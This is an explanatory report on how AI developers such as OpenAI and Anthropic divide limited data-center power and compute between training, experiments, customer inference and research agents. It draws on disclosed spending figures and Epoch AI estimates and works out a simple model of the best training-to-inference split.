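# How AI developers divide scarce power between training, customers and automated research

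## Why must power be divided, and between which uses?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models and, in most cases, sell access to them. Everything they do with a model takes compute, the computing capacity of specialized chips in data centers. These chips run on electricity, and each site can draw only a limited amount at one time. This limit is the site's power capacity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). A company that has reached its limit must choose between uses, because power used to train the next model can't also be used to answer customers' questions at the same time. The opportunity cost of a megawatt is what its best alternative use would have produced.

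The research institute Epoch AI, in *AI energy use*, puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time. Its year-end figures were about 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Capacity is growing fast, but in any given month it is nearly fixed.

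### From the grid connection to the calculation

At a site with a 100 MW grid connection, cooling, lighting and electrical losses use some of the power before it reaches the computing (IT) equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 for large AI sites at full load, which leaves 71 MW for IT equipment. Network switches and management machines outside the servers reduce this by a factor of 1.14, to 63 MW. Inside the servers, ordinary processors, storage and internal connections reduce it by a further factor of 1.53, which leaves about 41 MW for the GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the AI arithmetic. These factors come largely from the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200. Real sites will differ, partly because some cooling systems are up to twice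 as efficient as others.

Power draw is an even less exact guide to how much useful calculation gets done. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined measurements of an eight-GPU server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark records. Even the most demanding training work drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kW, and an idle server still drew 1.8 kW. In one run that trained an image classifier in small batches, the server averaged 4.6 kW even though its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, probably because they were waiting for memory. Epoch AI puts the typical average draw of whole data centers at 60–80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest.

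Fleets mix several kinds of chip, so a common unit helps. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into about 1.74 million H100e. It does so by assuming that OpenAI's new power each year went to the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at about that time. Hence:

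1,900,000 kW ÷ 1,740,000 H100e ≈ 1.1 kW per H100e

One megawatt of IT power supports roughly 900 H100e. This figure depends on two assumptions. The first is the chip mix, which is uncertain, so Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet is wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar fleet size, 1.64 million. The second assumption is that OpenAI's 1.9 GW refers to IT power, not the power of whole sites. Epoch AI considers this 90% likely. If that is right and the PUE is 1.4, the sites need about 2.7 GW from the grid or their own generators, or 1.5 kW per H100e.

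The rate also changes with each generation of chips. An actual H100 takes about 1,450 W of IT power. A GB200 takes about 2,090 W but counts as 2.53 H100e, so each H100e takes only about 830 W. This is why OpenAI's power grew between nine and ten times in two years while its compute grew about 17 times. A developer with fixed power can therefore gain compute by replacing old chips with new ones, though only as fast as it can obtain and install them.

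### The competing uses

In training, a developer repeatedly feeds data through a model, checks the output and adjusts the model's internal numbers. In inference, the model produces output with those numbers fixed. The uses that compete for power are more varied than these two terms suggest.

| Use | What the chips do | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Train the version of a model that the company releases | A new model to sell |
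| Experiments | All other research runs: tests of ideas, small trial runs, failed runs, unreleased models | Knowledge of what to train next |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Let a model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model | Better performance on tasks such as programming |
| Synthetic data | Let a model write, rewrite or filter training material | More or cleaner data |
| Commercial inference | Serve customers, whether they pay or not | Revenue and users |
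| Internal inference | Run models for the company's own staff and research agents | Faster research and engineering |
| Safety work | Alignment research, safety testing, monitoring of models | Knowledge of a model's risks, and some control over them |

The table's rows overlap. RL can be part of a final training run or the subject of an experiment, and much safety testing consists of running a model and reading its output. Partly for this reason, "safety compute" has no agreed definition. Public figures are less detailed than the table and mostly separate research and development from serving customers. The two were roughly equal at OpenAI in 2025.

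RL counts as training, but it includes inference, because a model must produce its attempts before anyone can score them. The common shorthand "training against inference" can therefore mislead. The share of RL that is inference depends on whether one counts arithmetic or chip time. By a common rule of thumb, training on a piece of text takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model over it, so if a developer trained exactly once on every attempt, producing the attempts would take only about a quarter of the arithmetic. It can take a larger share of chip time, because a model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with the chips often waiting for memory, whereas the training step can process a whole attempt at once. Developers also discard many attempts. Producing attempts can thus easily occupy most of the chips for most of a run, and those chips are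 unavailable for other uses even when they are working slowly.

Research agents also blur the line between training and inference. These are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps, for instance by correcting training code, launching a test and reading the result. An agent's own work is inference, just like a chatbot's answer to a customer, but the tests it launches may be training. A developer could therefore report a sharp rise in inference that had nothing to do with customers. It is more useful to classify power by whether it serves customers now or supports the developer's own research.

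### Why money does not quickly raise the limit

A company short of power can try to buy more, but it will have to wait for it. PJM Interconnection, the biggest US grid operator, serves 67 million people across 13 states. Before connecting a large data center, it must study the effect on the grid, which now takes two years. On November 16, 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a combined process that would take 12 months, The Business Times reported in *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. A trade group of data-center companies had warned in October that the change might lead to longer delays. Faster studies alone would not add to the electricity supply, and PJM's region is already about 6.8 GW short, more than twice what OpenAI's entire fleet needed at the end of 2025.

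The data center must then be built, which takes around two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The site needs its own power plant and cooling equipment as well as the chips. xAI's Colossus 1 cluster was an exception, reportedly built in 122 days after xAI heard that the job would take two years. Residents may also object to new data centers. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed them in their communities.

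The size of the connection queues is weaker evidence of scarcity than it seems, because many requests are speculative or duplicated. The Texas grid operator had 438 GW of large projects waiting in June 2026, almost 90% of them data centers, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. That is more than fourteen times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025, and nobody expects to build it all. The head of the power producer Vistra told investors that speculation by developers had inflated the queues, especially in Texas, as Howland (2026) reported in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* explains that developers file the same project with several utilities and wait to see which can deliver first. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities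 to commit to only about 28% of the 1,066 GW requested across the United States. When the utility company Exelon began to demand financial commitments, its high-probability data-center load fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. The length of the connection studies is a better measure of scarcity, since real projects have to wait for them too.

There are ways around the queue for a grid connection. The Abilene site starts on its own gas-fired generators and connects to the grid later. A data center can also offer to cut its load sharply for the 1% to 5% of the time when the grid is under most strain, in return for power it would not otherwise get. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, published by Works in Progress, argues that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the right place. It seems that developers can get more power at a price, but rarely within the current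 quarter.

### Power or chips?

Some analysts go further and argue that power is no longer the main constraint. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written in March for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) say that "we are now firmly in the silicon shortage phase". Their argument rests on one production process, N3, at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all the main families of AI chips are moving to in 2026. They expect AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They argue that TSMC cannot add enough capacity for two years because it must first build the cleanrooms. Stratechery quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that the big cloud companies, which had arranged their power years ahead, told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

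Memory is also in short supply. Managers at the memory maker Micron confirmed that some AI servers ship with less memory than their builders wanted and could not say when supply would match demand, the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reported in *半導体メモリー大手マイクロン決算が映す｢終わりの見えないメモリー不足｣*. But OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has warned chipmakers against all counting on the same few buyers, since those buyers can open data centers only so fast, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. In *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) points to growing unease among the lenders who finance data center construction.

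These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. A cloud company that secured its power years ago waits for chips, while a newcomer with chips on order may wait for a grid connection. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, named logic chips, memory and power as the three bottlenecks.

Whether chips or power run out first makes little difference to how a developer divides capacity. If chips run out first, the developer must still split the same fleet between the same uses, but the scarce unit is a chip instead of a megawatt. The limit does affect what the developer should do with old hardware. If power is the only limit, it should replace its H100s, because a GB200 would get about three-quarters more compute from the same electricity. If chips are the limit, it should keep every working chip running. Chiam and colleagues observed that rental prices were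 rising even for chips of the H100's generation, almost two generations old by then. That fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of power alone, although new racks also need liquid cooling, and not every older hall can take them.

### Which sites suit which use

Developers cannot move computing capacity freely between uses. A large training run spreads a single calculation over many chips that must constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them on one site with fast links. Epoch AI expected the largest run to need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. Microsoft's planned Fairwater site would have twice that compute and need 3.3 GW, so it could host such a run on half its power. Developers can also train across several sites, which would let them use spare power wherever it is, but this adds points of failure. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that single-site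 training will remain the norm over the same two years.

Serving customers is much less demanding. Each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and a company can put copies in many places, including sites of under 50 MW. The sites don't have to be near the customers either, because a signal from Texas takes only about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model takes roughly 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

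A 600 MW campus can train a model this month and serve customers the next. Twelve separate 50 MW sites can serve customers just as well, but they are poorly suited to a large training run. They can still run small experiments and research agents, and they can generate the attempts used in RL if they send the results back to the site where the model is being updated. Automated research therefore competes with customers for nearly every megawatt a developer has, while a large final training run competes only for the big sites.

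Contracts and hardware further limit how developers can divide power. Cloud companies also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over the chips used for this, so it cannot switch them to research. Microsoft's share of this business may use as much as a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's own fleet. Such sales probably used about 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that about half of the power in Anthropic's fleet went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips. Software tuned for one kind of chip needs further engineering work to run on another, so switching power to a different use may take weeks even when it is nominally available.

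## How do AI developers divide their computing power now?

No leading AI developer publishes how many megawatts it devotes to each use. Outsiders rely on leaked investor documents, a few share prospectuses and Epoch AI's estimates based on them, and nearly all the figures are in dollars or chips. The share of compute spending that goes to research and development (R&D), which includes training, appears to have fallen at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic, the two largest independent developers. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic spent at least half of its budget on R&D and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least two-thirds a year later.

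### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors documents that journalists at The Information and The New York Times later saw. They put that year's compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI amortized the research cost, meaning that it spread the cost over several years in its accounts, so $1 billion was only one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled it:

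$3 billion training + $2 billion research = $5 billion R&D

$5 billion ÷ ($5 billion + $1.8 billion) ≈ 74% of all compute spending

Epoch AI combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. The guess about amortization has a modest effect: the R&D share would be 77% with a three-year period and 69% with no amortization. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the press has reported a higher figure for inference. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites $2.4 billion for inference and hosting together, which would lower the R&D share to 68%. Under all of these estimates, OpenAI spent at least twice as much on R&D as on serving customers.

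OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 was reportedly $16.3 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the inference part from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, the share of revenue left after paying for inference. The other 67% of revenue is about $8.8 billion, or 54% of the compute bill. Epoch AI estimates R&D compute at about $8 billion, or 49% of the bill. The two estimates add up to slightly more than the total, but both are close to half. Sevilla and colleagues also use a 40% inference share when they divide staff costs. This is inconsistent with their $8.8 billion estimate and is probably left over from before March 2026, when they raised their inference estimate.

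OpenAI spent about 60% more on R&D in 2025 than in 2024, while its inference spending grew more than fourfold. The Information reported that serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues infer from this that free users, who earned OpenAI nothing directly, took 40–50% of inference compute. OpenAI's spending in 2025 was therefore roughly half R&D, a quarter paying users and a quarter free users.

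Ed Zitron later reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. This supports the revenue figure and the general scale of the compute bill, but not how that bill was split. The payments to Microsoft probably also include its share of OpenAI's revenue.

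### Final runs take a small part of R&D

Only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models that it released. To estimate this, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, since training comes some months before release. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives:

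63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Epoch AI estimates that all the final training runs together cost roughly $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. The ranges are wide. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the amount of calculation and converted it to dollars at standard prices.

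This was one company in one year, but two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, using the same one-quarter delay.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs of released models |
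|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The cost of a run depends on how much calculation it took, how fast the chips worked and what an hour of chip time cost. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their rated peak speed in ordinary training. Chips run slower in RL because so much of it is inference. Denain and Wu put the RL figure at 5–20% in the main text of their article but 1–10% in the appendix.

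A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than a leading developer, which may have to test many ideas at increasing scale to find the few that work. A follower can learn about those few from publications and rumors, or by studying how the finished model behaves. It can also train on the leading model's output, a practice called distillation. Even knowing only that something is possible helps a follower decide what to try. Running fewer experiments lets it put more of its R&D compute into the final training run.

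MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, for distillation. But much of MiniMax's high figure comes from an uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to about 12%, which is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai doesn't fit well. Its share is close to OpenAI's, and the true share may be lower still, since its prospectus omits the cost of the R&D hardware it owns. Estimates for three companies, with such wide error margins, aren't enough to establish whether followers experiment less, but they do show that final runs are a small part of R&D in companies of very different sizes.

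A training run that takes a tenth of a year's spending can still use a large share of a company's power while it lasts. At 1.45 kW per H100, training GPT-4.5 would have needed 58 to 145 MW of IT power. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024, so it had about 0.35 GW in the middle of the year if the growth rate was steady. Training GPT-4.5 would then have used between a sixth and two-fifths of OpenAI's power for several months.

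### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic published its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so outsiders still rely on leaks for its figures.

Anthropic reports its total compute and infrastructure costs. It separately reports its cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. The other two rows below are estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

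| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Commercial inference, paid and free, fell from at most 49% of Anthropic's compute spending to at most 34%, while revenue rose fourteenfold. Spending on compute for paying customers a little more than doubled, while spending on R&D and internal use grew about fivefold. The R&D figure includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so it would also include any increase in spending on research agents.

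Anthropic states in the filing that it works in an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute", so customers' low share of compute does not mean they wanted little more. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic links to having bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Cheaper serving also helped, and the shortage presumably did too, since Anthropic could not spend more on customers than it had capacity for. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so it is unclear from the filing how much of customers' low share was due to a decision to protect research.

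Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, more than in the whole first half. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that about $5 billion of computing capacity came from short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts. Over the first nine months, compute made up $18.8 billion of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

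The prospectus also provides a check on earlier leaks. The Information had put Anthropic's 2025 cloud compute spending at $6.8 billion. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The 8% difference is small, especially as the prospectus category may be broader. This gives some reason to trust similar leaks about OpenAI, at least for totals.

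Both companies plan to add much more capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the company internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, roughly half of it due before the end of 2030. These totals don't show how the companies will divide that capacity. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and can decide later what each part will do.

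### How much compute the five largest developers have

Even the total computing power of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is an estimate. The figures below are Epoch AI's for December 2025 and cover research, training and inference together. The power column shows reported or leaked capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other three companies, it shows the median divided by 977 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, Epoch AI's midpoint for Nvidia chips and Google's TPU chips.

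| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | IT power, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.6 GW |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.0 GW |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.6 GW |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because it runs mainly on two large sites whose chip counts its parent company has largely disclosed. In the same project's documentation, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

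The main input, Anthropic's 1.4 GW, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in the answer. The figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. Still, two Amazon sites alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, which makes a total above one million plausible.

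The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for another reason: each is a division of a company with many other uses for the same chips. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 3.4 million were in operation. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of its AI compute goes to Google Cloud. But Google Cloud both rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic, and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

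0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of 3.4 million H100e ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Neither percentage comes from a disclosure, and Epoch AI gives ranges of 20–61% for the first and 40–81% for the second. Outside estimates don't narrow these ranges much. SemiAnalysis has put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. If half goes to Cloud, only a tenth would be left for search, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little.

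At Meta, the main competing use for chips is the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. These systems support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has a strong reason to give them chips. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", but this includes spending unrelated to AI, so it reveals little about how Meta divides its AI chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets about half, with a range of 33–80%, and acknowledges that this is rough.

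None of this shows how DeepMind or Meta divides its share between research and customers. The best clue for DeepMind is "Alphabet-level activities", an item in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It consists mainly of shared AI research and development and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's total R&D costs, including staff, were $19 billion. Epoch AI tentatively infers from these figures that DeepMind had about one million H100e for R&D, slightly more than OpenAI's roughly 900,000.

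### OpenAI's split in megawatts

If OpenAI divided its power as evenly as its spending, the 1.9 GW that it had at the end of 2025 would break down as follows:

- R&D: 1,900 MW × 50% = 950 MW
- Paying users: 950 MW × 50–60% ≈ 475–570 MW
- Free users: 950 MW × 40–50% ≈ 380–475 MW

These figures are for IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, R&D and inference would each need about 1.3 GW of total site power. If final training runs still used a tenth of R&D power, as in 2024, they would average 95 MW, but no public figure confirms that share for 2025.

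The spending covers all of 2025, but 1.9 GW was the capacity on December 31. If capacity grew exponentially at a steady rate from 0.6 GW, it averaged about 1.13 GW over the year, or about 565 MW each for R&D and inference. The split may also not have been even on December 31, since inference was growing faster than R&D.

A dollar also buys different amounts of power in different places. On the averages above, OpenAI paid about $14 million per megawatt in 2025. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $19 million. Prices vary even more between contracts. Long-term cloud contracts cost around $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI cites from SemiAnalysis, and DeepMind probably pays less than $1 because it uses its parent company's chips. Google, on the other hand, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity that Epoch AI puts at about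 280,000 H100e:

$920 million ÷ (280,000 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

If a developer spent half of its budget on capacity at three times the normal price, it would get only a quarter of its chips that way. Short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Customers' share of Anthropic's spending would overstate their share of its power if it used this expensive capacity mainly to serve them, and understate it if it used the capacity mainly for research.

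Spending is a better guide to how a developer divides its capacity than to how it divides its electricity or calculations, because some work keeps chips busier than other work. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, since researchers wait between tests, jobs fail and code needs correcting. If OpenAI's other R&D work used its chips half as efficiently as its final runs in 2024, those runs would have done about 17% of the R&D arithmetic for 9.6% of the money. Electricity use would differ too. The effect on power capacity is smaller, because the developer has to reserve enough for the chips whether they are busy or not. Spending is similar, in that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use.

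Amortization could make R&D's share of 2025 compute spending look smaller than it was. If OpenAI still spread part of its research compute costs over several years, its 2025 accounts would include some of the smaller research bill from 2024 and leave out some of the larger one from 2025. Epoch AI corrected for this in its 2024 estimate by doubling the research figure, but the direct reports for 2025 may not be corrected this way.

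Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models have the opposite effect. OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes the chips behind them, which Epoch AI now puts at up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding a full quarter gives:

(950 MW + 475 MW) ÷ (1,900 MW + 475 MW) = 60% for customers

In May, Epoch AI treated a quarter as the likely figure and a half as the upper limit, which would give customers 67%. OpenAI can't move these megawatts to research, but they matter when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, whose compute bill includes the compute used when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude.

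Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. If it divided that power as it did in the first half of 2026, at least 920 MW went to R&D and internal use and at most 480 MW to customers. That is about as much power for R&D as OpenAI had, although Anthropic's total was only three-quarters of OpenAI's. The comparison mixes two periods and relies on OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's capacity, but even with a substantial error, OpenAI would still have devoted a much larger share of its power to customers.

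## What division would be best if the total were fixed?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW and cannot get more this year. The simplest theoretical answer is that training and inference should each get roughly half, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2025. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes this argument, starting from the coincidence that a training run and a year of OpenAI's inference used similar amounts of compute. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at that time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so one training run used as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI argues that developers can substitute training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, and benefit from doing so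 until the two are about equal.

### How training and inference replace each other

A developer can often reach the same quality of answer by using more compute for training and less for each request, or the reverse. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far this exchange can go. It counts only the range where the marginal rate of exchange was better than 6 to 1. The table converts the results from powers of ten to plain factors.

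| Technique | What the developer does | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Trains a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning | Removes the least important parts of a model and retrains it | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search | Lets a game-playing program look further ahead | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Lets a model make many attempts and keeps a correct one | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
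| Repeated sampling, costly checking | The same, but each check is expensive | 10× | 28× |
| Chain of thought | Lets a model write out intermediate steps | no estimate | no estimate |

Overtraining and pruning both use more compute in training so that serving the model takes less. Overtraining works because the compute needed to serve a model rises with its size but not with the amount of data it was trained on. Pruning also makes the model smaller, but it requires several rounds of retraining. A developer that removes 20% of the model's internal numbers in each round, until a tenth are left, needs about 4.5 times the original training compute.

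Repeated sampling and chain of thought do the reverse. The millionfold range for repeated sampling applies only where a computer can check answers with little computation, for instance by running a program through automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to meet this condition. They studied tree search using the board game Hex. At weak levels of play, cutting training compute by a factor of ten required about 40 times as much compute for search, and near perfect play, more search could no longer make up for less training.

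A developer can combine techniques, but those that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Villalobos and Atkinson put the combined saving at a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their evidence comes from separate fields: language models for overtraining, image models for pruning, Hex for search, and programming and mathematics for sampling. It shows that the exchange is possible in many fields, but it doesn't give a single rate for a commercial model that handles many kinds of task.

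### Deriving the rule

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that saving a factor of ten on one side costs somewhat more than a factor of ten on the other. Epoch AI ignores the "somewhat more" and assumes an even exchange. Take a developer that spends 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 arithmetic operations) on training and 100 zettaFLOP on inference. It can train ten times as much and spend a tenth as much on inference, and its users will notice no difference:

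1 + 100 = 101 zettaFLOP before

10 + 10 = 20 zettaFLOP after

The developer gets the same performance for a fifth of the compute. Any further exchange in either direction would raise the total again.

The exchange need not be even. Suppose that β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. Let T and I be the amounts of training and inference with the lowest total for a given performance. The developer could move to 10^(−βt) × T and 10^(αt) × I, for any number t, without changing performance. If T + I is already the minimum, a very small move must leave the total unchanged, so the saving on one side equals the extra cost on the other:

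βT = αI

Training's share of the total is therefore α/(α+β), and inference's share is β/(α+β).

For example, let one order of magnitude of training replace two of inference, so that β = 1 and α = 2. Training should get two-thirds. If the developer has 300 zettaFLOP and splits it 150/150, it can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cut inference by 0.2:

150 × 10^0.1 + 150 × 10^(−0.2) ≈ 283 zettaFLOP

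This is a saving, so the even split was not the best one. From a split of 200/100, the same move costs more:

200 × 10^0.1 + 100 × 10^(−0.2) ≈ 315 zettaFLOP

The opposite move also raises the total, to about 317 zettaFLOP. Epoch AI concludes that the shares respond only mildly to the rate of exchange. One share would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and the measured techniques are far from either ratio.

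Epoch AI ignores the "somewhat more", but it matters because it turns the single best split into a range. At the table's average rates, overtraining adds 1.2 orders of magnitude of training for each 0.7 saved on inference, so it reduces the total computing power needed only if training has less than 37% of it. Repeated sampling, when checking answers is expensive, adds 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference for each one saved on training, so it reduces the total only if training has more than 59%. Between 37% and 59%, neither exchange reduces the total. The rates are averages over a wide range and come from different kinds of task, so these figures are only illustrative. But they suggest that the theory supports only "somewhere around half" as an answer.

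### Dividing 1,000 MW

Epoch AI's version fixes the performance and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. A developer short of power has the opposite problem, because its total is fixed and it wants the best performance. The same exchange rates apply. Performance stays constant whenever T^α × I^β stays constant, so the developer should maximize that product subject to T + I = P, where P is its total power. Setting the derivative of α ln T + β ln(P − T) to zero gives:

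α/T = β/I, hence T = P × α/(α+β)

With 1,000 MW and an even exchange (α = β), training and inference get 500 MW each. If α = 2β, training gets 667 MW and inference 333 MW. This assumes that the developer trains its next model while serving the current one, and that training and serving take equally long.

Under the formula, the best split of power doesn't depend on the relative efficiency of training and inference or on the number of requests. If inference gets only half as much arithmetic out of a megawatt as training does, the best split is still 500/500, though training then does two-thirds of the arithmetic. If twice as many requests arrive, the shares stay the same and each request gets half as much compute. That may be reasonable for a service that can shorten its answers, but not for one whose answers are already as short as they can usefully be.

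A developer also loses little by missing the best split slightly. With α = β, splitting 1,000 MW 600/400 performs as well as dividing 980 MW evenly, and a 700/300 split performs as well as 917 MW divided evenly. The loss is serious at 900/100, which performs only as well as 600 MW divided evenly. Even if an equal split were best, a company that gives two-thirds of its power to research, as Anthropic recently did, would be wasting only about 6% of its total power.

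### The value of the last megawatt

At the best division, the last megawatt is worth the same in every use, and the equation α/T = β/I is a special case of this condition. If the last megawatt were worth more in training than in inference, the developer could gain by moving it. When α = β, with 300 MW in training and 700 MW in inference, moving 10 MW to training raises T × I by 1.9%. At 500 MW each, the same move lowers it by 0.04%.

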